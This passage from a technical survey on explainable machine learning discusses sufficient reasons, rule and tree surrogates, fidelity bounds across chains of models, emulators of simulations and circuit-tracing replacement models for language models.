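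His classification had 30 sufficient reasons. Across all its decisions, the classifier had 506 sufficient reasons, each consisting of 9 to 13 votes. These rules are exact, but a list of 30, each with at least nine conditions, is hard to take in. Shih and colleagues timed their algorithms but did not test whether people understood the results.

Darwiche and Hirth summarise a long list of sufficient reasons for a decision with a complete reason, which joins them all with "or". In their example, a college admits applicants who passed the exam and also have a previous application, good grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are weak. The two sufficient reasons for admitting him are the exam with the previous application and the exam with the work experience. The complete reason is the exam together with either the previous application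 or the work experience. The exam is *necessary*, since it occurs in every sufficient reason, and changing it alone would reverse the decision. Changing several necessary features at once might not reverse it, because the new combination could have a sufficient reason of its own for the same decision.

Sufficient reasons can also reveal bias. Suppose the college also accepts a rich hometown as meeting the extra condition. Susan, a first-time applicant from a rich hometown, passed the exam and has good grades but no work experience. Darwiche and Hirth's method yields the statement that she would be admitted even with weak grades, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The network's tables show that hometown has some influence, but not that it can decide a case like hers.

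### One reason without a diagram

Compilation can be unnecessary if a user wants only one reason for one decision. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that, for naive Bayes, sorting the features by how much each could change the odds is enough.

The patient with all three findings has odds of 24. Setting every finding to absent, its least favourable value, lowers the odds to 1/24. Restoring x₁ changes its factor from 1/4 to 4, which multiplies the odds by 16 and raises them to 2/3. Restoring x₂ multiplies them by 9 and raises them to 6, which exceeds 1, so x₁ and x₂ are a sufficient reason. No sufficient reason has fewer findings, because the most influential ones were restored first.

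A finding that counts against the decision has nothing to restore, so it never enters a reason. In Marques-Silva and colleagues' example, a classifier infers a radio listener's age group from the stations the listener likes. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 or 4, and the classifier answers "young". Liking station 1 and disliking station 2 are enough for that answer. Liking station 3 is not part of the reason, because it is more common among older listeners.

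The NP-hardness proof therefore applies to constructing the whole diagram, and a single explanation of a naive Bayes decision can be computed quickly. The shortcut works because each finding multiplies the odds by a factor that does not depend on the other findings. In the medical network, the effect of raised calcium depends on whether the patient is in a coma, so it has no single factor to sort by. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks and their Computational Complexity*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, shows that finding sufficient reasons for Bayesian network classifiers in general is co-NP-hard. It also shows that finding a smallest set of inputs whose change could alter the answer is NP-hard, even for networks whose probabilities are quick to compute.

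Recent work also studies how hard it is to compute explanations for other models. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) analyses the complexity of similar explanations for decision trees, rule lists, Boolean circuits and combinations of them, all of which have transparent internal mechanisms. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt et al. (2025) find that explanations based on changed inputs are often hard to compute and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate. Explanations of a model's decisions can therefore be hard to compute even when the model itself can be inspected.

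### Exact rules and fitted rules

The three rules of the example hold for all eight inputs because they follow from the network's numbers. One could also follow the procedure for building a surrogate by running the network on a sample of patients and fitting a rule list to its outputs. If the sample contains no patient with x₂ and x₃ but not x₁, the rule "x₁ and at least one of the others" matches every output in the sample but is wrong for the missing kind of patient.

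Such patients make up 8.3% of those the network would generate, so a random sample of 20 will include none of them about 18% of the time. The fitted rule has a fidelity of 100% on that sample but only 91.7% on patients in general. It is an approximate surrogate for the classifier, whereas the exact rules reproduce its decisions without error. A fitted list may be identical to the exact rules, but only a check that covers every input can establish this.

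*ReasonX* (2026), a language for querying explanations, extracts rules from decision trees and estimates their fidelity. Fitted rules need this estimate, but rules derived from a compiled Bayesian network do not, as long as the network and threshold are the ones the user wants explained. If the Bayesian network were a surrogate for a neural network, the rules would be no more faithful to the neural network than the Bayesian network is.

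Anchors fall between exact and fitted rules. An anchor is a set of input values that makes the same answer highly likely but not certain. In the three-finding example, fixing x₁ alone keeps the answer at yes for 83% of the patients the network would generate with that finding. If all combinations of x₂ and x₃ were equally common, the figure would be 75%. Fixing both x₁ and x₂ keeps the answer at yes for every patient, whatever the distribution. An anchor can be shorter than a sufficient reason, but its strength depends on the expected distribution of inputs.

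Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, regards explanations without guarantees as useless in practice, because the same explanation may fit both an approved loan and a rejected one. This is a serious defect if a rejected applicant uses the explanation to decide what to change. But someone who wants a rough idea of how the classifier works may find it more helpful to know that x₁ usually determines the classifier's output than to have three exact rules.

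The guarantee can also make a reason longer than it needs to be, because it covers inputs that never occur. If every real patient had at least one of the results x₂ and x₃, then x₁ alone would ensure a yes, but the exact rules would still require a second finding. Marques-Silva's survey includes work that restricts explanations to possible inputs.

### Contrastive explanations and arguments

A sufficient reason explains why the network gave its answer, but people often want to know why it did not give a different one. *Persuasive Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks* (Koopman and Renooij, 2021) combines a sufficient reason for the actual answer with a smallest change to the evidence that would produce the answer the user expected. The method works on the network directly, without compiling it, and allows variables with more than two values.

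The example network was Child, which diagnoses heart disease in newborns and distinguishes six diseases. Given four findings, the network's most probable disease was PAIVS, while the imagined user expected TGA. Two findings were enough for PAIVS: a report of an enlarged left ventricle and a chest X-ray showing too little blood in the lungs. The search also found four changes that would have led to TGA. The simplest replaced the X-ray result with one showing too much blood in the lungs, and the others changed two or three findings.

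The method examines sets of findings from the largest to the smallest and skips those that earlier results rule out. For Child, it computed the most probable disease for 39 of the 60 possible combinations of findings. In the worst case, it has to examine all 2ⁿ sets of n findings, and each set may require several computations in the network, which are NP-hard in general. But the probabilities remain available, and Koopman and Renooij suggest using them to choose which explanations to show.

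Contrast alone recovers only part of what the rules leave out. In the three-finding example, reversing the answer takes two changes when the odds are 24, but only one when they are 6 or 1.5. The number of changes therefore does not distinguish a probability of 86% from one of 60%.

Other methods explain the reasoning that leads to a conclusion. Renooij's overview includes scenarios, which present the evidence as a story, and argument graphs, which arrange it for and against a conclusion. In the medical network, an argument graph could show the coma as support for a tumour and the raised calcium as weakening that support, because it is another possible cause of the coma. This shows how the findings interact, which a list of sufficient conditions would not.

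The 2022 paper on MAP-independence instead examines whether evidence not yet collected could change the conclusion. A conclusion is MAP-independent of an unobserved variable if it remains the most probable one whatever the variable's value. In the three-finding example, a patient with x₁ and x₂ gets a yes regardless of x₃, so testing for x₃ cannot affect the decision. For a patient with x₁ but not x₂, the result of that test determines the answer.

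## Decision trees and forests that change role

A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input, and the path from the first question to the answer reads as a rule. *ReasonX* is software for querying such trees. A user can ask which rule a case fell under, or which changes to the case would have led to a different answer. The tree can have any of three roles, depending on how its developer trained it:

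| Role of the tree | Training inputs | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use | the data set | the true labels |
| Global surrogate | the data set | a black box's outputs |
| Local surrogate | artificial neighbours of one case | a black box's outputs |

Turning the model in use into a global surrogate requires changing little more in the code than the labels argument. The learning algorithm, the depth limit and the form of the queries stay the same. The same kind of tree can therefore belong to either of two groups in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), which lists decision trees as transparent models and surrogate models as a form of post-hoc explanation.

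### One query, two meanings

*ReasonX* turns each path of a tree into a set of linear inequalities and combines them with the user's own conditions. In one example, a tree with a single split predicts 0 if x₁ + x₂ is below 5 and 1 otherwise, so it predicts 0 for the case (2, 2). If the user asks what would produce a 1 with x₁ unchanged, the solution is any x₂ of at least 3, and the nearest such case is (2, 3).

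If the tree is the model in use, this answer is certain. But suppose the tree is a surrogate for a black box that switches from 0 to 1 when x₁ + x₂ reaches 5.2. The query still has the solution (2, 3), but the black box outputs 0 there. If x₂ can go up to 10, the black box outputs 1 on about 97% of the range from 3 to 10. The rule therefore has high fidelity, although it is wrong for the nearest case it covers.

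For this reason, the software can check a surrogate's contrastive answers against the black box. For a rule, it draws 10,000 random points from the region that the rule describes and reports the share for which the black box's prediction matches the rule's. For a single case, it runs the black box on that case. A tree that is itself the model in use needs no such check, because its predictions come from its rules.

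Each rule also comes with a "confidence", whose meaning depends on the tree's role. *ReasonX* gives rules from two trees for one person in the Adult Income data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. One tree was the model in use, and the other was a surrogate for XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. In the second case, the surrogate and its target both used trees.

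| Role of the tree | Rule for "more than $50,000" | Confidence | What the confidence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | capital gain above 7,055.5 and age above 20 | 0.988 | how often the true answer is "more than $50,000" |
| Global surrogate | capital gain above 7,073.5 and education level at most 12.5 | 0.994 | how often XGBoost answers "more than $50,000" |

The higher confidence does not make the surrogate's rule more reliable for predicting this person's income. Overall, XGBoost was right in 85.1% of cases and the tree in use in 80.2%, while the surrogate matched XGBoost in 92.1%. If all three figures describe the same cases, the surrogate's own accuracy could be anywhere from 77.2% to 93.0%. The accuracy of the tree in use also does not determine how well it would serve as a surrogate, since it could agree with XGBoost on anywhere from 65.3% to 95.1% of cases.

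A test for bias shows the same difference. For 1,000 people, *ReasonX* reports how often changing only a person's recorded sex could reverse the tree's prediction.

| Depth of the tree | Tree as the model in use | Tree as a surrogate for XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 12.0% | 4.8% |

The middle column describes three different models, so all three figures can be correct. The right-hand column describes three surrogates for a single XGBoost model. That model's real rate does not depend on the depth of a surrogate, so at most one figure can be correct for it. According to *ReasonX*, XGBoost appears less affected by this kind of bias than the tree in use, but at depth 3 the figures for sex suggest the opposite. Changing the recorded sex and running XGBoost again on each of the 1,000 people would measure its real rate for sex without a surrogate.

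Even a tree that people can read in full may need explaining. Marques-Silva's survey describes a published decision tree for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis. One path to the diagnosis includes questions about a stiff neck, vomiting and petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). But being over five and living in a rural area is a sufficient reason for the diagnosis, whatever the patient's symptoms. Someone following the path could easily miss that the symptoms make no difference. This is a defect in the diagnostic tool if doctors use the tree, but if the tree were a surrogate for another model, it would be a reason to test that model on patients without symptoms.

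### Tests on credit data

*ReasonX* reports results for trees of depth 3 on five credit data sets, with XGBoost as the black box that the surrogates approximate. The second column below is calculated from the number of cases in each class. The last column gives the share of 100 test cases for which a local surrogate produced at least one contrastive rule, meaning a rule for getting a different answer.

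| Data set | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of the tree in use | Fidelity, global surrogate | Fidelity, local surrogate | Cases with a contrastive rule, local surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 76.1% | 80.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% | 100% |
| South German Credit | 70.0% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 95.2% | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 93.3% | 93.6% | 98.3% | 87.4% | 100% |
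| Default of Credit Card Clients | 77.9% | 78.0% | 92.1% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 55.5% | 84.5% | 90.5% | 99.1% | 80% |

On the Give Me Some Credit and Default of Credit Card Clients datasets, the tree in use is hardly more accurate than predicting the same outcome for everyone. Its rules describe the tree exactly, but they are little help in predicting who will repay a loan. A surrogate's high fidelity can be just as uninformative if the black box nearly always gives the same output.

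The local surrogates for South German Credit have a fidelity of 95.2%, but they produced a contrastive rule in only 65 of 100 cases. If the black box gives all the artificial neighbours the same output, a surrogate that always repeats this output has perfect fidelity but cannot show what would change it. The method of generating neighbours probably contributed to the missing rules, because it varied only continuous features, and only three of this data set's 20 features are continuous. All ten features of Give Me Some Credit are continuous, and every case received a contrastive rule, although fidelity was lower.

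*ReasonX* also compares the software with DiCE, which searches for small changes to a case that reverse a model's output. On the Adult Income data, the nearest contrastive case from a depth-3 surrogate was 0.065 away on average, compared with at least 0.82 for DiCE, on a scale where each feature can add at most 1. DiCE found an answer for every case and the surrogate for 96%. But the surrogate's nearest cases lie at the edge of its regions, where a small error in the boundary matters most. The comparison reports the surrogate's overall fidelity, but not how many of these nearest cases XGBoost would have classified differently.

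With a required confidence of 95%, rules from the depth-3 surrogate were right about XGBoost 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.0% for anchors, which are rules that make an answer likely but not certain. This comparison has a similar complication, because the surrogate gave a rule in only 70% of cases, while the anchor search always returned one. The surrogate's average therefore leaves out the cases in which it was least certain. *ReasonX* leaves user studies to future work.

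### A random forest as the target

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicts whether a patient's risk of type 2 diabetes is high or low. Their data covered 578 patients of one healthcare provider, with 384 features drawn from diagnoses, prescriptions and demographics.

A tree-learning algorithm runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. If every question splits the cases evenly, only about 31 of 1,000 cases remain on a branch after five questions. Bastani and colleagues solve this problem by generating artificial patients:

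1. Fit a probability distribution to the features of the real patients.
2. For each branch of the unfinished tree, draw 1,000 artificial patients who meet all the conditions on the path to it.
3. Run the forest on them and find the question that best separates its high-risk outputs from its low-risk ones.
4. Extend the branch where a new question helps most, and repeat until the tree reaches the chosen size.

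As the number of samples grows, the extracted tree provably approaches the tree that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. This does not guarantee that it approaches the forest, because a small tree may be unable to reproduce a forest however many samples there are. The extracted tree also varied from run to run because the samples were random. With 20,000 samples per branch, two trees extracted from the same forest matched on average at 67% of their corresponding nodes, compared with 25% for an older method.

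On patients kept out of training, the extracted trees had higher fidelity than those from two earlier methods at every size compared. Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity with the F1 score, using the forest's outputs as the correct answers. Against the true diagnoses, the forest had an F1 score of only 0.24. Because only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, labeling every patient high-risk would score about 0.21. The tree may therefore closely match a forest that is barely useful.

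Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning for their user study. The tasks included identifying high-risk groups and working out how a change to a patient would affect the prediction. The students did at least as well with the extracted trees as with rule lists or similar explanations. This is evidence that people with such training can read the trees, but not that the trees describe the forest accurately. Bastani and colleagues also report that a physician confirmed a causal problem their explanations had revealed.

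### Putting the surrogate into use

Suppose a hospital replaces the forest with the tree extracted from it. The tree's splits stay the same, but its fidelity to the forest no longer matters. The hospital now needs to know how often the tree diagnoses patients correctly, which requires a new test against true diagnoses.

Results from Bastani and colleagues on other medical data show why the existing scores cannot replace this test. All the figures are F1 scores.

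| Data set | Target | Target's score against true labels | Extracted tree's fidelity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | random forest | 0.966 | 0.957 |
| Dermatology | neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Prostate cancer | random forest | 0.749 | 0.900 |
| Prostate cancer | neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 |

Neither column of scores measures how well the extracted tree predicts the true labels. For prostate cancer, the tree imitates the forest better than the forest predicts the disease, so it would be misleading to cite the tree's fidelity of 0.900 as evidence of its diagnostic accuracy. If the hospital instead kept the forest and wanted to explain it with a tree trained on true diagnoses, it would have to measure that tree's fidelity to the forest.

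Measured fidelity also depends on the choice of test inputs. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) examines attacks that copy a model by querying it, including attacks on random forests. It reports fidelity on test data and on inputs spread evenly over the input space. The evenly spread inputs show how well the copy matches the target's boundary everywhere, including where real cases are rare. *ReasonX* also samples evenly when it checks a contrastive rule, and acknowledges that the result may differ from fidelity on real data.

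### A random forest as the surrogate

In *ASTERYX* (2021), Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues used random forests to explain other models. They wanted sufficient reasons for the decisions of any classifier, but computing these requires a logical formula equivalent to the classifier. Such formulas are available for naive Bayes classifiers and some neural networks, but for other models they may be unknown or too large to use. A surrogate avoids the difficulty of encoding the original model, as *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) also explains. The method fits a random forest to the classifier's outputs near one case, translates the forest into a logical formula and computes the reasons from that formula.

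Their example is a neural network that identifies Republicans and Democrats from the same 16 congressional votes as the naive Bayes classifier in the previous section. The network was 95.74% accurate. The surrogate was a forest of three trees, which matched the network on 91.66% of cases near the one being explained. One of the trees predicts "Republican" only if the politician voted for aid to El Salvador and also either for freezing physicians' fees or against duty-free exports. The forest predicts "Republican" if at least two trees do.

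For the politician in the example, all three trees answer "Democrat". The formulas for the trees imply exactly three sufficient reasons for this answer:

- a no on physicians' fees and a no on El Salvador
- a no on El Salvador and a no on education spending
- a no on physicians' fees, a no on education spending and a yes on the MX missile

Each of the naive Bayes classifier's sufficient reasons contained at least nine votes. The forest's reasons are shorter partly because its three trees use only eight of the 16 votes, whereas the neural network may use all of them. The reasons may therefore be short because of the surrogate rather than the network.

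The reasons also apply to cases far from the one the forest was built around. A reason with two votes guarantees the forest's answer for all 16,384 combinations of the other 14 votes. These combinations differ from the original case in seven votes on average, but the forest only had to match the network near that case. Boumazouza and colleagues found that forests generally matched the original model about 95% of the time, but this figure does not measure how often a sufficient reason for the forest is also one for the model.

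Marques-Silva raised this concern in 2022, noting that past work had not shown in practice that explanations computed for a surrogate were accurate enough for the complex model. In the voting example, one could test this completely by fixing the two votes in a reason, running the neural network on all 16,384 combinations of the other votes, and checking whether its answer ever changes.

### A neural network in either role

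Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, designed a neural network that can be either a predictor or a surrogate. Their explainable neural network (xNN) computes

f(x) = μ + γ₁h₁(β₁ᵀx) + … + γ_K h_K(β_Kᵀx)

Each βₖᵀx is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a small separate network learns the curve hₖ that transforms it. The model multiplies each result by a weight γₖ, adds them up, and adds a constant μ. Since each curve depends on a single number, users can plot it. A penalty during training pushes unneeded weights to zero, which leaves fewer curves to read.

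Vaughan and colleagues tested xNN as a predictor on simulated data from the formula

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃x₄ + 0.3x₅² + noise

The network's mean squared error on new data was 0.0028, close to the minimum of 0.0025 set by the noise. The network has no unit for multiplying two inputs, so it represented the product x₃x₄ with two quadratic curves. This works because x₃x₄ = ¼(x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₃ − x₄)².

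xNN can serve as a surrogate when it is trained on the predictions of another model, such as a random forest. A neural network then explains a forest, the reverse of the arrangement in *ASTERYX*. The plotted curves still show exactly how xNN computes its output, but the forest does not compute quadratic curves, so the plots describe the forest's behaviour only as far as the two models' outputs agree.

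Both simulations in the paper train xNN directly on the data, so they measure its prediction error, not its fidelity as a surrogate.

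## Models that are surrogate and target at once

Boumazouza and colleagues used a random forest as a surrogate for a neural network, then computed sufficient reasons from the forest, which made it a target too. Chains like this arise when a surrogate is easier to work with than the original model but still too complicated to read.

### A chain of three models

Let f be a neural network that nobody can follow, b a surrogate for f, and r a set of rules that explains b. Here b is the earlier classifier that outputs yes when at least two of three findings are present, ignoring the probabilities behind its outputs. Its exact rules r are "x₁ and x₂", "x₁ and x₃" and "x₂ and x₃". Suppose that f outputs yes when x₁ and at least one of x₂ and x₃ are present. This function was earlier a flawed surrogate for b, but here it is the model that b imitates.

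| Findings present | f | b and r | The rule "x₁ alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | yes | yes | yes |
| x₁ and x₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| x₁ and x₃ | yes | yes | yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | no | yes | no |
| only x₁ | no | no | yes |
| only x₂ | no | no | no |
| only x₃ | no | no | no |
| none | no | no | no |

f and b differ on one input of eight, the patient with x₂ and x₃ but not x₁. Since r matches b on all eight, r also differs from f on that patient alone.

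Explanations can differ even when the models' outputs agree. For a patient with all three findings, f, b and r all output yes, and r gives "x₂ and x₃" as a sufficient reason. That reason is sufficient for b but not for f, which would output no if the patient had x₂ and x₃ without x₁. Comparing the models' outputs for this patient would not reveal the error.

A rule can also describe f more accurately than it describes b. The cruder rule "x₁ alone", which answers yes whenever x₁ is present, differs from b on two inputs but from f on only one. For the patient with x₂ and x₃, the rule differs from b, but b differs from f, so the rule agrees with f. Its fidelity to b is 75%, compared with 100% for r, yet both rules have 87.5% fidelity to f.

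### How disagreements add up

The fidelity of r to f has a guaranteed minimum if one knows how often r disagrees with b and how often b disagrees with f. On any input where r agrees with b and b agrees with f, r also agrees with f. So whenever r and f differ, at least one of those two agreements must have failed. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which gives

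P(r ≠ f) ≤ P(r ≠ b) + P(b ≠ f).

If r matches b on 95% of inputs and b matches f on 95%, then r matches f on at least 90%, and the actual agreement may be much higher. For the rule "x₁ alone", with all eight inputs equally likely, the upper bound on disagreement is 2/8 + 1/8 = 3/8, but the actual disagreement is 1/8. With yes/no answers, two disagreements on the same input always cancel, so the exact disagreement between r and f is the sum of the two disagreement rates minus twice the probability that both occur. For numerical outputs, a similar bound holds on each input: |r − f| ≤ |r − b| + |b − f|.

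All three probabilities must refer to the same distribution of inputs. If a developer compares b with f on real patients and r with b on artificial ones, the sum of the two rates may not be an upper bound on how often r and f differ on either group.

The bound applies to outputs, not to reasons. A fidelity score is an average, so a rare disagreement hardly affects it. But a sufficient reason is a claim about every input it covers, and a single exception makes it false. Suppose there are 20 yes/no findings, b always answers yes, and f answers yes unless all 20 are absent. The two models disagree on one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. Yet no findings are needed to guarantee a yes from b, while every sufficient reason for a yes from f includes at least one finding that is present.

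A set of findings that guarantees b's answer also guarantees the same answer from f only if f gives that answer on every input the set covers. In the three-finding example, "x₁ and x₂" passes this test because f's answer is yes whether or not x₃ is present, but "x₂ and x₃" fails.

### Emulators of slow simulations

One run of a detailed simulator may take hours, so engineers run it on a small, well-spread set of inputs and train a fast emulator on the results. The emulator may be a neural network, an ensemble of trees or a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that emulators inherit the simulator's opacity and add uncertainty and assumptions of their own. The emulator therefore needs an explanation too, which puts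 it in position b in the chain.

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to two simulators. One calculates the properties of designs for DRAGON, a hybrid-electric aircraft, and always gives the same result for the same design. The other simulates urban segregation through the interactions of many individual agents, and its results vary randomly between runs. Saves and colleagues trained emulators for both and explained these emulators with Shapley values, the additive contributions that SHAP computes, and with partial dependence plots.

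A partial dependence plot shows how an emulator's average output changes with one input, or with a small group of inputs A. For each value of A, it averages over the remaining inputs C:

b_A(x_A) = average of b(x_A, X_C) over the distribution of X_C

A plot with 20 values of x_A and 1,000 settings of the other inputs needs 20,000 model runs. At an hour per run, a simulator would take more than two years, while an emulator may take seconds. Speed is the main reason to explain the emulator instead of the simulator, but the plot then also contains the emulator's errors.

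Saves and colleagues stress that the aim is to explain the simulated system. Many methods do not separate the effects of the simulator's data from those of the emulator's internal structure. Choosing the most accurate emulator does not solve this, because equally accurate emulators can rely on different inputs, which Saves and colleagues call the Rashōmon effect. They warn that engineers might base decisions on an artefact of the emulator.

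Suppose, for example, that a simulator computes x₁ + x₂, with both inputs spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1. One emulator has learned x₁ + 0.8x₂, and another has learned 0.8x₁ + x₂. Both account for 98% of the variation in the simulator's output and have the same average error. But dependence plots make x₁ look more influential for the first emulator and x₂ for the second, although the simulator gives both inputs equal weight.

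Saves and colleagues propose comparing explanations across emulators and with the simulator, and using the differences to decide where to run the simulator again. In the example, three runs would be enough to correct both plots: one with both inputs at zero, and two with one input at 1 and the other at zero. Agreement between emulators is weaker evidence than agreement with the simulator, since emulators trained on the same few runs can all miss the same narrow effect.

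Two runs of the segregation simulator with the same settings can end differently. If an emulator fits the chance results of particular runs, its plots will show noise. Saves and colleagues therefore try to separate the simulator's randomness from the emulator's approximation error.

The coding of the inputs can also distort an explanation. Developers often turn the choice between three engine types for an aircraft into three yes/no inputs. An attribution method may then treat these inputs as independent and evaluate an aircraft with two engine types at once. The emulator's output for this impossible aircraft affects the explanation. The method of Saves and colleagues keeps such a choice as a single variable.

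### Replacing part of a language model

Researchers at Anthropic built a longer chain to study how language models work. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read.

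Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, and only a small fraction of them are active at a time. A feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

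ŷˡ = W_dec^(1→l) a¹ + … + W_dec^(l→l) aˡ

Here xˡ is the state of the model at layer l, aˡ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷˡ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output yˡ. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷˡ and yˡ, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. The transcoder has to match the target's MLP output at every layer, unlike a surrogate fitted only to the target's final outputs.

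The targets were Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model with 18 layers. The *replacement model* keeps the target's original attention but uses the transcoder's estimates in place of the MLP outputs. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. With this transcoder, the replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so that easy predictions would not inflate the score.

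A match on half of the prompts is far better than chance but too low for a reliable stand-in. This is partly because each layer receives the altered output of earlier layers, so a small error can grow from layer to layer. The bound on accumulated disagreement does not limit this growth, because it applies to disagreement between whole models that receive the same input.

### Exact agreement on one prompt

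To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model with error terms. At each layer and token, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, and add it as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values on this prompt. The resulting *local replacement model* reproduces the original model's activations and outputs exactly.

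The local replacement model matches the original model by construction, and only on the chosen prompt. Suppose one MLP output is 2.0 and the transcoder estimates 1.7. The error term is 0.3, and adding it to the estimate gives 2.0. On another input, the MLP output is 3.0 and the transcoder estimates 2.2. Adding the old error term gives 2.5 instead of 3.0. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the local replacement model as identical to the original only on the given input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the exact match to error terms that absorb whatever the transcoders miss. A fidelity of 100% is therefore not evidence that the features explain the prediction.

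Ameisen and colleagues then explain the local replacement model with an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If two features with activations 2 and 3 connect to t with strengths 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1 and −0.6, a total of 0.4. Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes this simple addition possible.

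A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the less influential parts. With their usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". The diagram that a reader finally sees is several steps away from the language model:

| Object | What it stands in for | What changes |
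|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | the language model | features replace the MLPs |
| Local replacement model | the language model on one prompt | error terms restore the outputs, and attention stays fixed |
| Attribution graph | the local replacement model | only active features and their linear effects appear |
| Pruned graph | the attribution graph | nodes and edges with little influence disappear |
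| Supernode diagram | the pruned graph | groups replace individual features |

The error terms also limit what the graph can explain, because they have no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt entirely through features. A completeness score also gives partial credit for influence that traces only part of the way back. On one prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while a graph from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. In one of the worst cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-text request for malware, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

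Freezing attention leaves another gap. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but cannot show why the model attended to it. The model did so because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before, which is the part of the computation a reader would most want to know.

### Testing the graph on the original model

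Researchers can test an attribution graph's predictions about the original language model without relying on the replacement model's outputs. They change a feature's activation, insert the result into the original model and observe the effect.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that determines its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed in the nineties, as expected if the path for the size was still working. The last digit 8 would fit the sum 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiment supports the separation into two paths more strongly than it supports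 any detailed account of how the model calculates the last digit.

They also ran a broader test across 20 prompts, removing each feature in turn and comparing the effect on later features with the influence predicted by the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects were in the same order. In a separate test, they made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

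Some of the agreement in these experiments is automatic. When attention is frozen, one feature directly affects another through the same connection strengths that the graph uses, so testing that effect nearly always confirms the graph's prediction. The experiments are informative when they test whether later effects also follow as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues also usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. They think their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a coarse level, but that the details could be much improved.

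*DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. It also removes features in the original model, because a graph that is consistent with the replacement model may still mispredict the original. It tests the graphs of 86 features from its own case studies, so its results may not hold for other features.

### The same outputs by a different route

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, an animal that biologists study to learn about another species. The paper objects that matching outputs is a behavioural test, which cannot distinguish between mechanisms that always produce the same outputs. The objection is fair for the match on 50% of prompts. It is weaker against interventions, because researchers observe their effects in the original model. In the paper's example, replacing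 a feature for Texas with one for California changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". But the features come from the transcoder and may not correspond to any part of the original model.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case where the mechanism of the target is known. The target computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two units per input:

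|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A transcoder trained on random inputs found the same units. Olah then made one point, with a value of 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature for this specific point, although the target has no such unit. The penalty on active features explains why: one memorised feature is cheaper than three general ones.

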